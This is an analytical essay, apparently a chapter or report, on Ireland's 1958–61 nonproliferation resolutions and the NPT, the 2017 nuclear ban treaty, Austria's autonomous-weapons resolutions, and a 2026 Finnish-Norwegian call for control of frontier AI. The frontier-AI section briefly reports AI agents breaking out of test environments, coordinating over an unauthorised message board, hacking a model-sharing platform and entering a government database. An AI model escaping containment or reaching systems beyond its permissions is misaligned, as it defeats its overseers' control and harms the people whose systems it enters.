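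Mexico did the most to turn these complaints into treaty language. The August 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. In September, Mexico proposed amendments that would have required technically advanced parties to contribute to peaceful nuclear development elsewhere, strengthened the promise about peaceful explosions, protected regional treaties such as the one Latin American states had just signed, and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

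Washington and Moscow adopted much of this in January 1968, usually in a weaker form. Article IV calls for help only from parties "in a position to do so", and Sokolski notes that Mexico and Spain failed to make nuclear aid a firm duty. Article VI requires the parties to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but not to reach a result.

The superpowers had a practical reason to give way. Burr's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* shows from American documents that their negotiators knew the treaty needed the support of non-nuclear states in the Assembly. Officials in Washington worried that support in West Germany, India and Japan would be lukewarm unless the treaty addressed the discrimination between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

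Italy, which was behind much of the debate on duration, wanted the non-nuclear states' promise to expire after a fixed time, so that the superpowers would have a reason to disarm before it came up for renewal. Switzerland also preferred a limited term. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty. They also allowed for a review conference every five years. Any party may withdraw if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject endanger its supreme interests, but Nigeria failed to get the frustration of the treaty's disarmament aims listed as a ground for withdrawal. The parties made the treaty permanent in 1995. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of that decision, credits American diplomacy with achieving what the two superpowers together could not during the Cold War.

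Sokolski thinks the additions changed the treaty's logic. In the Irish version, every state gains when fewer states have the bomb, so none needs compensation for going without it. In the articles that follow, non-nuclear states give up something valuable and are entitled to technology and disarmament in return. He is right that the two ideas conflict. If each new nuclear state raises the risk of accidental war, it makes little sense to press others to disarm by threatening to build the bomb.

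But he overstates how much opinion had changed by the mid-1960s. India had already objected in 1960 and 1961 to leaving the existing arsenals alone. Aiken had postponed the argument about fairness, and Mexico, India and Sweden took it up once there was a treaty to bargain over.

### Ireland's decision to stay out of the details

Aiken could have joined them, at least in the Assembly. The memorandum of November 1964 explains why he did not. African governments had called that July for an international conference to conclude a treaty, but Aiken's department thought it better "to leave the initiative to the nuclear powers" and the Geneva committee. In October India asked Ireland, Sweden and others to join it in putting nonproliferation on the Assembly's agenda. They all declined because India had not shown them its draft resolution.

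Aiken also refused to say whether the Multilateral Force was compatible with his own resolution. He considered the resolution's terms "quite clear", although the two superpowers were reading them in opposite ways. He reasoned that the fleet was still hypothetical and that American law left control of the weapons with the president. He therefore argued that all states should press for an immediate agreement on the lines of resolution 1665 instead of waiting for a problem that might never arise. In the Wilson Center essay, O'Driscoll adds that Ireland left the detailed provisions to the nuclear powers because of their knowledge of, and interests in, nuclear energy.

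Aiken had a good tactical reason for this. Both sides were still quoting the Irish text, and any ruling from him would have lost him one side's support. He had taken the same approach when he introduced the resolution in 1961 and, according to Ronan's report, asked the nuclear powers to negotiate however they thought best. But this approach meant that Ireland, the country most closely identified with the treaty, contributed little to the terms that non-nuclear states obtained.

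Aiken's position hardened as the treaty took shape. The Department of External Affairs' *Extracts from a Memorandum for the Information of the Government* (24 April 1968) instructed the Irish delegation to press for early signature, co-sponsor a suitable resolution and oppose any postponement. Aiken thought delay would produce no significant changes, and that most states would drop their reservations once they could sign, as they had with the test ban.

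He was nearly right. The Assembly's debate that spring led the co-chairs to strengthen the provisions on peaceful nuclear energy at the end of May, but the main obligations stayed as they were. Most states eventually joined, though France and China waited until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have.

### Architect or superpower deal

The abstract of O'Driscoll's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama describes Aiken as the "central architect" of the first multilateral nonproliferation initiative and resolution 1665 as the treaty's direct antecedent. O'Driscoll stresses that the hardest governments to win over were Ireland's friends, the United States and its NATO allies, because Aiken had to persuade them that nonproliferation served their own interests. He argues in the Wilson Center essay that the October 1958 exchange of promises became a regular part of the Irish resolutions and eventually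 part of the NPT. He also credits Aiken with seeing that only the great powers could build a global agreement and that they had a common interest in doing so.

Political scientists who study the treaty usually begin with that common interest. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in a game-theoretic study of superpower collusion, combine two older views of the treaty, as a grand bargain in which most states give up the bomb in return for benefits, and as a cartel in which states that already have the bomb keep others from getting it. They argue that nonproliferation could become widespread only if the superpowers acted together to coerce some states, which was practical only if most others complied voluntarily. In their account, the superpowers learned to collude from early cases in which new nuclear states disrupted their alliances.

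Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, gives the United States the leading role. He argues that since 1945 it has tried to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among friends and enemies alike, to protect itself from attack and keep its freedom of action. Treaties were one of its tools, along with alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and even preventive military action. In a later essay, *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, Gavin (2019) writes that research on these efforts has done much to undermine the idea of a grand bargain.

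Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, puts the cartel's problem into a simple model. Two rival states decide whether to build the bomb. Let *z* measure how intense their rivalry is and *c* what a bomb costs. If neither builds one, each gets 0. A state that is alone in having the bomb gets *z* − *c*, its unarmed rival gets −*z*, and if both build one each gets −*c*. The nuclear powers offer each state a benefit *a* for signing and threaten a penalty *d* for refusing. Leaving cheating aside, a state signs if

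*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

With *z* = 5 and *c* = 3, a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 1 are just enough. With *z* = 10, they fall short by 5, and the nuclear powers must add something, such as a security guarantee, or accept that the state will not sign. Verdier finds examples of all these cases. Mexico and Peru signed readily. The United States used its supply of reactor fuel and its military presence to stop South Korea from buying a plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty.

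This condition does not depend on who drafted the treaty or how widely the Assembly approved of it. If the model describes most states, Ireland's part was small, because Ireland could offer no benefits and threaten no penalties. But in the model, a state gains from having the bomb even when its rival has none. Aiken assumed that many governments would arm only out of fear that others would, and for those governments a joint promise not to arm has value even without benefits or penalties.

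The evidence gives Aiken some support. Sixty-two governments answered the UN inquiry that Sweden's resolution had set up, and Sokolski reports that most made their promise conditional on the same promise from particular neighbours or from their whole region. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that his country could build a bomb quickly but did not want to, and that much would depend on whether West Germany got one. He hoped an agreement between the great powers would spare his government the decision. But answers to a public inquiry did not bind the governments that gave them, and the South Korean case shows that some states needed more than reassurance. Coe and Vaynman's theory covers both kinds of state, and the Irish exchange of promises falls under its voluntary part.

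The order of events suggests that the Irish resolution did not lead directly to the treaty. The Assembly adopted it unanimously in 1961, and nothing followed for more than two years. Negotiations advanced when the Multilateral Force had lost support and China had tested a nuclear weapon. Accounts that credit the superpowers fit this timing better, but they do not easily explain why the United States spent much of the decade after April 1957, when Dulles saw the common interest, protecting its freedom to share nuclear weapons with its allies.

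Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of Italy's nuclear policy, makes a similar objection in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017). He thinks that work like Gavin's puts slightly too much weight on continuity, and that wider Cold War strategy took priority over nonproliferation whenever the two conflicted. He argues that the superpowers turned to nonproliferation as the Soviet Union approached nuclear parity and both wanted to stabilise Europe, with West Germany as Moscow's main worry. The American telegrams of 1960 support him on priorities. Both superpowers had long wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small, but in the mid-1960s they became willing to give up more for it.

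### Without Ireland

Without Ireland's campaign, the treaty would probably have been concluded at about the same time, because its timing depended on the Multilateral Force and on how the superpowers viewed Germany and China. It would probably also have been negotiated in the same place, because Washington and Moscow set up the Geneva committee to deal with disarmament in general and would have used it for this treaty anyway.

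The two-sided form would very likely have appeared without Ireland too. It was in the American paper of 1957, and any treaty meant to stop new states from acquiring nuclear weapons has to deal with both suppliers and recipients. Nonproliferation might have taken longer to become a subject of its own. The United States resisted treating it separately until 1961, and Ireland raised it at every session from 1958 until then. India and Sweden were interested enough to have tried the same, but India's complaints about the existing arsenals and Sweden's questions about foreign bases would have met stronger Western resistance.

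Ireland's greatest effect was on which text the Assembly approved. Without resolution 1665, the Assembly's main statement of 1961 would have been the Swedish one, which raised the question of refusing to host foreign nuclear weapons. Sokolski points out that the Soviet Union included this idea in its own disarmament plan the next year. Moscow could then have cited the Assembly in Geneva to oppose the American weapons in Europe. Because of Ireland, it had to argue from a text that both sides had endorsed and that did not affect those weapons. When London and Washington drafted a treaty in 1964, they could present it as the answer to a request from the whole UN, proposed by a country that had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no military alliance.

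That legitimacy covered little beyond the exchange of promises. By 1965 the non-nuclear states wanted the balance described in resolution 2028, and the superpowers had to win their votes with the articles on energy and disarmament. India, which had supported the Irish resolutions, still abstained on the treaty and never signed it.

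## Two later campaigns without the major powers

Ireland's campaign led to a treaty partly because both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states. Small states have since run campaigns that the strongest powers did not want to succeed, and Ireland has taken part in two of them. One produced a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The other is a series of annual General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, which Austria has led since 2023.

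### From humanitarian conferences to a ban

The NPT obliges its parties to negotiate on nuclear disarmament but not to achieve it, and by 2010 many non-nuclear states had lost patience. That year the treaty's review conference expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then held conferences on those consequences. Delegations from 127 states came to Oslo in March 2013, 146 to Nayarit in Mexico in February 2014 and 158 to Vienna that December. Doctors, climate scientists and relief organisations presented evidence that no government or international body could adequately help the survivors of even one nuclear explosion over a city. The five nuclear states recognised by the NPT boycotted the first two meetings, but the United States and Britain came to Vienna.

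The new subject gave small states more authority. The nuclear powers can claim expertise and secret knowledge about deterrence that others lack, but any country that would have to cope with fallout or failed harvests has a reason to be heard about them.

Austria ended the Vienna conference by pledging to help close what it called a legal gap. Treaties banned biological and chemical weapons, but none banned nuclear weapons. More than 120 states eventually endorsed the pledge. In 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led a draft resolution calling for negotiations on a ban. South Africa had itself built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them.

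As in 1960, the United States urged its allies not to support the resolution. In a paper circulated to NATO in October 2016, it warned that a ban could interfere with nuclear planning, training and the movement of nuclear forces through allied territory. It had asked allies to abstain on the Irish resolution, but this time it asked them to vote no and to stay away from any negotiations that followed. The First Committee approved the draft by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Assembly adopted it that December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions.

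The sponsors used the Assembly because it could decide by majority. The UN's usual forum for such treaties, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, requires consensus and had not produced a treaty since 1996. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference in New York adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

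The 2017 result looks like the Irish majorities of 1959 and 1960, but it is weaker evidence of agreement because nearly all the opponents were absent. The governments that doubted the Irish resolutions took part in those votes and abstained, so the record showed whose support was missing.

### What the treaty requires and who has joined

The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Members also may not allow nuclear weapons on their territory or help anyone else with a prohibited activity, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. They must help people harmed by the use or testing of the weapons and clean up contaminated land under their control.

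The ban on hosting nuclear weapons settles a question that Ireland left open in 1961 to keep NATO's votes. The ban on threatening to use them goes further, because deterrence depends on that threat. A country that relies on American nuclear protection would have to change its defence policy to join, even if it hosted no nuclear weapons.

The ban treaty's drafters also made sure that the nuclear powers could not delay it. It needed ratification by any fifty states, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. The NPT, by contrast, could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all ratified it, along with forty other states.

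Membership has grown slowly since then. The treaty had 73 parties in February 2025. When its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the president of the General Assembly counted 75 parties and 26 other signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The 75 parties make up about two fifths of the UN's members, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

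### How the nuclear powers and their allies responded

On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they would never join it. They argued that it ignored the security problems that made deterrence necessary and could weaken the NPT. China and Russia joined them in a statement of opposition in 2018. In 2020, when the treaty was close to its fiftieth ratification, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw.

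There is little evidence so far for the charge about the NPT. The NPT's 2015 and 2022 review conferences failed over other disputes, the first over a proposed nuclear-free zone in the Middle East and the second over Russian objections to language about a Ukrainian power station. The May 2026 conference also ended without consensus. Members of the ban treaty describe it as a complement to the NPT, and it does not release them from any NPT obligation.

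For a few years some American allies moved slightly towards the treaty. Germany, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia observed its first meeting of members in 2022. Australia had been voting against the Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty, but abstained that October. The American embassy in Canberra warned that the treaty was incompatible with American nuclear protection, and Australia has not signed.

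This movement has since weakened. Germany and Norway stayed away from the third meeting, in March 2025, and Italy declined to observe it, as it had declined to observe the earlier ones. The meeting declared that deterrence rests on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) notes that European NATO members were meanwhile discussing a French offer of nuclear protection, and even weapons of their own. Sweden and Switzerland both voted for the treaty in 2017, but neither signed it, and Sweden has since joined NATO.

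Japan, which also relies on American protection, has gone as far as acknowledging the treaty. Its annual disarmament resolution mentions the treaty's adoption and entry into force, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). The First Committee approved the resolution in October 2026 by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. The resolution also criticised North Korea and called on nuclear states to meet their disarmament obligations, so the votes are weak evidence of attitudes to the ban.

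Some investors responded too. The Dutch civil service pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing social and international changes. The treaty may have contributed, but Norway's state fund had adopted a similar exclusion more than a decade before the treaty. The companies' main customers are the governments that want the weapons, and a fund that sells its shares hardly affects those governments' orders as long as other investors will buy the shares.

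### Whether stigma works without the holders

Supporters argue that a ban can change the behaviour of states that never sign it. A treaty, they say, makes a weapon less respectable. Banks and pension funds then stop financing the manufacturers, parliaments in allied countries question their governments, and treaty members refuse to assist with anything the treaty prohibits. As keeping the weapon becomes more expensive and politically harder, the state that holds it may eventually decide to give it up.

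Landmines and cluster munitions are the usual examples of campaigns that went ahead without the major powers. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it has hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991. It also stayed out of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, but the last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. Both cases suggest that a state can change its practice without accepting the rule.

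However, those weapons mattered much less to the states that gave them up than nuclear weapons do to the states that have them. An army can replace a minefield with other defences, but a government that relies on nuclear deterrence thinks nothing else would protect it as well. Even the stigma against mines has weakened as the threat from Russia has grown. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have since left the mine treaty because of that threat.

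Stigma also affects countries unequally. American officials complained in 1959 that only their side faced public pressure to obey Assembly resolutions, and the ban treaty has the same problem. Campaigners can lobby a Dutch pension fund or have a German minister questioned in parliament, but they have no comparable way to reach the makers of Russian or North Korean warheads.

The nuclear states show no sign of giving way. The president of the General Assembly told the 2026 review conference that more than 12,000 warheads remained and that the total was likely to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired that February. Supporters can fairly answer that norms take decades to work and that nobody knows how the arsenals would look without the ban treaty. But its effects so far have been marginal, limited to a few investors and, for a time, a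 few allies.

### What the nuclear ban's sponsors gained

The nuclear states had no shared interest in this rule. Under the NPT they kept their weapons and gained from everyone else's restraint, while the ban would require them to give up their weapons too. Each might prefer a world without nuclear weapons, but none wants to disarm if a rival might not, and a treaty that its rivals reject gives it no reason to disarm first.

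The sponsors went ahead anyway, so they could write the rule they wanted, including bans on hosting nuclear weapons and threatening to use them. A negotiation that included the United States would not have produced those bans. The sponsors also gained a regular forum with its own scientific advisers, where they could give weight to matters the nuclear powers had neglected. Kazakhstan, which chaired the March 2025 meeting, endured more than 450 Soviet nuclear tests on its territory. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025), the country's deputy foreign minister hoped that members could agree on ways to help victims and restore contaminated land, and raised the idea of an international trust fund. These practical gains do not depend on any nuclear state joining.

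The treaty adds less as a restraint on its own members. Nearly all of them had already promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many belong to regional nuclear-free zones. Most gave up little by signing, just as Ireland had little to give up in 1958. But Aiken wanted promises from non-nuclear states in order to obtain one from the nuclear powers, whereas the ban treaty took effect without any promise from them.

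### Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target with little or no human intervention once someone has activated it. Diplomats have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Seventy states delivered a joint statement on these weapons in the First Committee in 2022, and the following year Austria put a draft resolution on them to a vote there.

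In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called for new law on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), an international coalition campaigning for a treaty. Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026. Austria began with a much smaller request and has asked for more each year. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

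| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the secretary-general collecting the views of states and others, and a place on the next year's agenda |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Talks in New York in 2025, open to every UN member |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion in Geneva of the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations |
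| 2026 | 163 in favour | Vote due in December | Negotiation of an agreement |

Support was broad from the start and has changed little. The Assembly vote rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, but much of that increase came from higher attendance, since 164 states had already supported the first text in committee. The final tally for 2025 comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the committee figure for 2026 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

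The modest first request worked much like Ireland's 1959 call for a study. Egypt's delegate voted for the 2023 text and said an algorithm must never be in full control of decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Other governments could vote for the text without taking that position. Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), welcomed the second resolution because it opened the New York talks to every country, but thought it asked for too little.

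Austria introduced the third text and called a legal framework with "clear red lines" a priority. Ireland, Mexico, Brazil and Switzerland were among the text's original sponsors. Switzerland had declined to join the nuclear ban, so its support shows that a government can back one of these campaigns without the other.

### How the major powers voted

Russia has opposed the resolutions from the beginning. It says existing law is sufficient and any discussion belongs in Geneva, where it can block a decision. India also voted against the 2023 resolution and China abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Action on Treaty* (2024). *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that the United States voted in favour in committee that year.

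In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting no. India switched to abstaining, and China abstained again. *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) also lists abstentions by Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, none of which had abstained in 2023. Ukraine was using increasingly autonomous drones to defend itself, and the others feared that they might have to do the same. Like the NATO governments of 1960, they had reason to avoid a commitment that a nearby enemy might ignore.

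The United States supported the campaign until 2024 but joined Russia in opposing it in 2025, after the Trump administration had taken office. The text had become more demanding, but that was probably not the main reason, because the United States also changed its vote on a separate resolution about military uses of AI. That resolution mainly arranged a three-day exchange of views, and the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats now saw it as a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. A government that rejects a three-day discussion is unlikely to accept treaty negotiations, however carefully Austria words its request.

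Ireland's experience was nearly the reverse, since the change of American administration in 1961 had helped Aiken.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's parties held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico had also been among the six governments behind the nuclear ban. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the consensus rule, a single objection would have been enough to block the proposal.

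The Swiss diplomat presiding over the conference explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an agreement, so the parties compromised and agreed to "develop" one. A group of government experts has two years to develop the agreement. The group will try to establish which weapons international humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war, allows states to prohibit and which they should regulate instead, and will recommend whether the result should be binding.

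Both sides accepted this wording while expecting different results, as happened with the Irish use of "control". But the Geneva mandate leaves open whether there will be a treaty, whereas the 1961 resolution settled that there should be one and outlined its two central promises.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Armies are already using weapons with autonomous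 functions, and a delay of two more years will give them time to buy equipment and write doctrine they will later want to protect.

### Whether the military powers share an interest

Unlike the nuclear states faced with a ban, the main military powers have some interests in common here. None of them wants a malfunctioning weapon to start a war, or an armed group to acquire cheap autonomous drones. The 2025 resolution mentions both miscalculation and proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". China has said since 2018 that it could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition covers only weapons that nobody could stop after launch, which few armies would want.

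But Austria's proposed rules, unlike a nonproliferation agreement, would apply to every army, and the most advanced armies expect autonomy to give them an advantage. Verification would also be difficult. Software can determine whether a drone needs an operator's approval before each attack, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside which version the drone will run in a war.

A narrower promise not to pass autonomous weapons to others would be closer to the Irish model, but it is unclear who would make it. In 1958 three states had tested nuclear weapons, and everyone knew which. Human Rights Watch lists China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye among the countries investing heavily in military AI, and civilian companies sell many of the components. With so many suppliers, autonomous weapons could still spread by most routes if only the three or four strongest powers made the promise.

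### What Austria gained and what remains open

Austria's resolutions let every UN member join a discussion previously limited to the CCW's 128 parties. They also made the opposition visible. In Geneva a government can block a text without a recorded vote, but the Assembly's public voting records show that only a handful of states voted against the resolutions, while more than 160 voted in favor.

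It is harder to know whether the resolutions produced the new mandate. The conference agreed to it a month after 163 states called for negotiations, and after more than ten years of talks. But the expert group's previous mandate was ending, so the parties had to decide what to do next anyway. The Assembly votes probably made it embarrassing to let the work lapse or merely continue the discussions, but they did not persuade the United States or Russia to accept a binding rule.

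If the experts fail to agree by 2028, the supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines and cluster munitions after CCW talks disappointed them, and the sponsors of the nuclear ban took a similar route through the General Assembly. The supporters would get clear prohibitions, but the armies whose conduct matters most would stay outside the treaty.

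Such a treaty could still do more than the nuclear ban to restrain its own members. Few parties to the nuclear ban had any prospect of building a bomb, but many of the 100 or so countries that want rules on autonomous weapons could buy such weapons within a few years. By signing, they would give up weapons they might otherwise have used.

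## Calls by smaller states for control of frontier AI in 2026

Austria's resolutions concern one military use of AI. In September 2026 a group of mostly small and middle-sized states addressed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so the governments that wanted more control had few ways to exercise it themselves.

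### The summer before the Assembly

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of OpenAI's test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the attack just as the General Assembly opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

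Some of the warnings came from the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that the heads of several other companies backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

The UN already had a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where states exchange views. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026.

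Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the two bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the Assembly could not review them, and possibly give them a stronger role in developing norms, until 2027 or 2028. He added that any member state could introduce a resolution at any time, and that the United States and China had each already done so on AI. Aiken used the same procedure in 1958.

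Interest was certainly high enough. In the general debate that September, 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five four years earlier.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched their appeal on 21 September, the day before Donald Trump addressed the Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, which contains three requests, each to a different group:

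1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
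3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which extra duties or consultations begin.

The first request is oddly addressed, because companies can test their own models but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the governments with the most authority over the leading developers had not signed. The signatories could pass their own laws, but these would reach an American or Chinese company only where it did business with them. That gives the European Union considerable leverage and countries such as Iceland or Moldova very little.

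The second request is the easiest to carry out because it builds on work governments had already begun. Sharing incident reports could help even if the United States and China stayed out, since Australia had just learned that a foreign company's agent could get into its systems.

The third request goes furthest, but the signatories asked states only to explore it. They also left open how the thresholds would work. Suppose the institution set one at the ability to break into a well-defended hospital network without human help, and an evaluator found that a new model could do this. The institution would call a meeting, but the text does not specify whether the evaluator would test the model before its release, whether the company would have to wait for the meeting, or what states could decide there. If the company's home government stayed away, the others could do little more than warn their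 hospitals, which would be useful but would not control the model.

Both leaders described the appeal more strongly than it was written. In the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb encouraged UN members to act so that such institutions would exist. Støre said that the most advanced models had to develop at a pace that kept them under control, although none of the three requests concerns pace. Aiken had also described his 1960 draft more strongly than it was written. The press sometimes went further. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, the signatories wanted "binding" international oversight, but the call does not use that word.

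### Who signed

Twenty-two leaders had signed the call when it was published. Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The other nineteen represented Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The total was twenty countries, though The Straits Times wrote of "over 20" a few days later. The call remained open to other leaders.

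None of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) signed, nor did any other state with nuclear weapons. Among small states with strong AI researchers or firms, Canada and Singapore signed, while Israel and Switzerland did not. Their absence is hard to interpret. Switzerland was an original sponsor of Austria's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, so it had no general objection to rules on AI.

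Eleven of the twenty countries belong to NATO. In 1960 ten NATO members abstained on the Irish resolution because they wanted to protect the alliance's nuclear plans. The 2026 call did not affect any arrangement the alliance depended on, and signing it did not commit any government to spend money or change a law. The signatures are therefore evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence of what these governments would do if Washington asked them to choose.

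Finland and Norway also published a joint leaders' statement, whereas Aiken submitted a draft resolution on which every UN member could be made to take a position. A statement is quicker, and no committee can amend it or vote it down. But it doesn't show which of the governments that didn't sign opposed the idea. Aiken's 1958 roll call showed that no government would deny the danger of more nuclear states, and he used that result for the next three years.

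### What the United States rejected

On 22 September, Trump told the Assembly that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said his government would watch the technology closely but encourage it. He also proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Trump meant AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks.

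The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, addressed the Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which France had arranged while it held the Council's presidency. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes Kratsios as saying that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator". He supported international dialogue as long as it did not become global governance, and he advised other governments to regulate on behalf of their own people, as Congress would.

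Kratsios said the administration was working with the leading companies to test new models, had set up clearing houses to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and could use existing law against harmful uses. But he rejected an international body with authority over any of this. He might have accepted a meeting called when a model crossed a threshold, as a form of dialogue, but he would not have accepted an institution that set standards and verified compliance.

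In 1958 American diplomats sympathised with Ireland's aim and found it awkward to oppose in public, which gave Aiken some leverage. Trump felt no such awkwardness, because he denied that the danger was serious. He has called AI risks a "hoax", The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports, and compared those who warn about them to people who had made failed predictions about global warming. He also described AI as a winner-takes-all race against China. A government that holds this view has no reason to accept even a mild common restraint.

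Positions like this can change with a new administration or after an accident. American policy on the Irish resolution changed within months of Kennedy's inauguration. But Kennedy's officials inherited a department that already wanted fewer nuclear states, and the Trump administration's public statements showed no similar wish to limit who has frontier AI, beyond wanting to stay ahead of China.

### What China supported

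At the same Security Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using a monopoly to preserve their technological lead, apparently referring to the United States. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he also called on countries to promote open-source AI and said that technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He invited other states to join China's initiative for global AI governance.

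The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, so it seems a more promising partner than the United States for a small state with a draft resolution. But China's quarrel with Washington is about access, which a nonproliferation norm would restrict. If the states and companies that lead in AI promised not to hand their best models to anyone else, the result would look much like the monopoly Fu Cong condemned. Chinese companies also publish many of their models openly, and the norm would require China to stop this at some level of capability.

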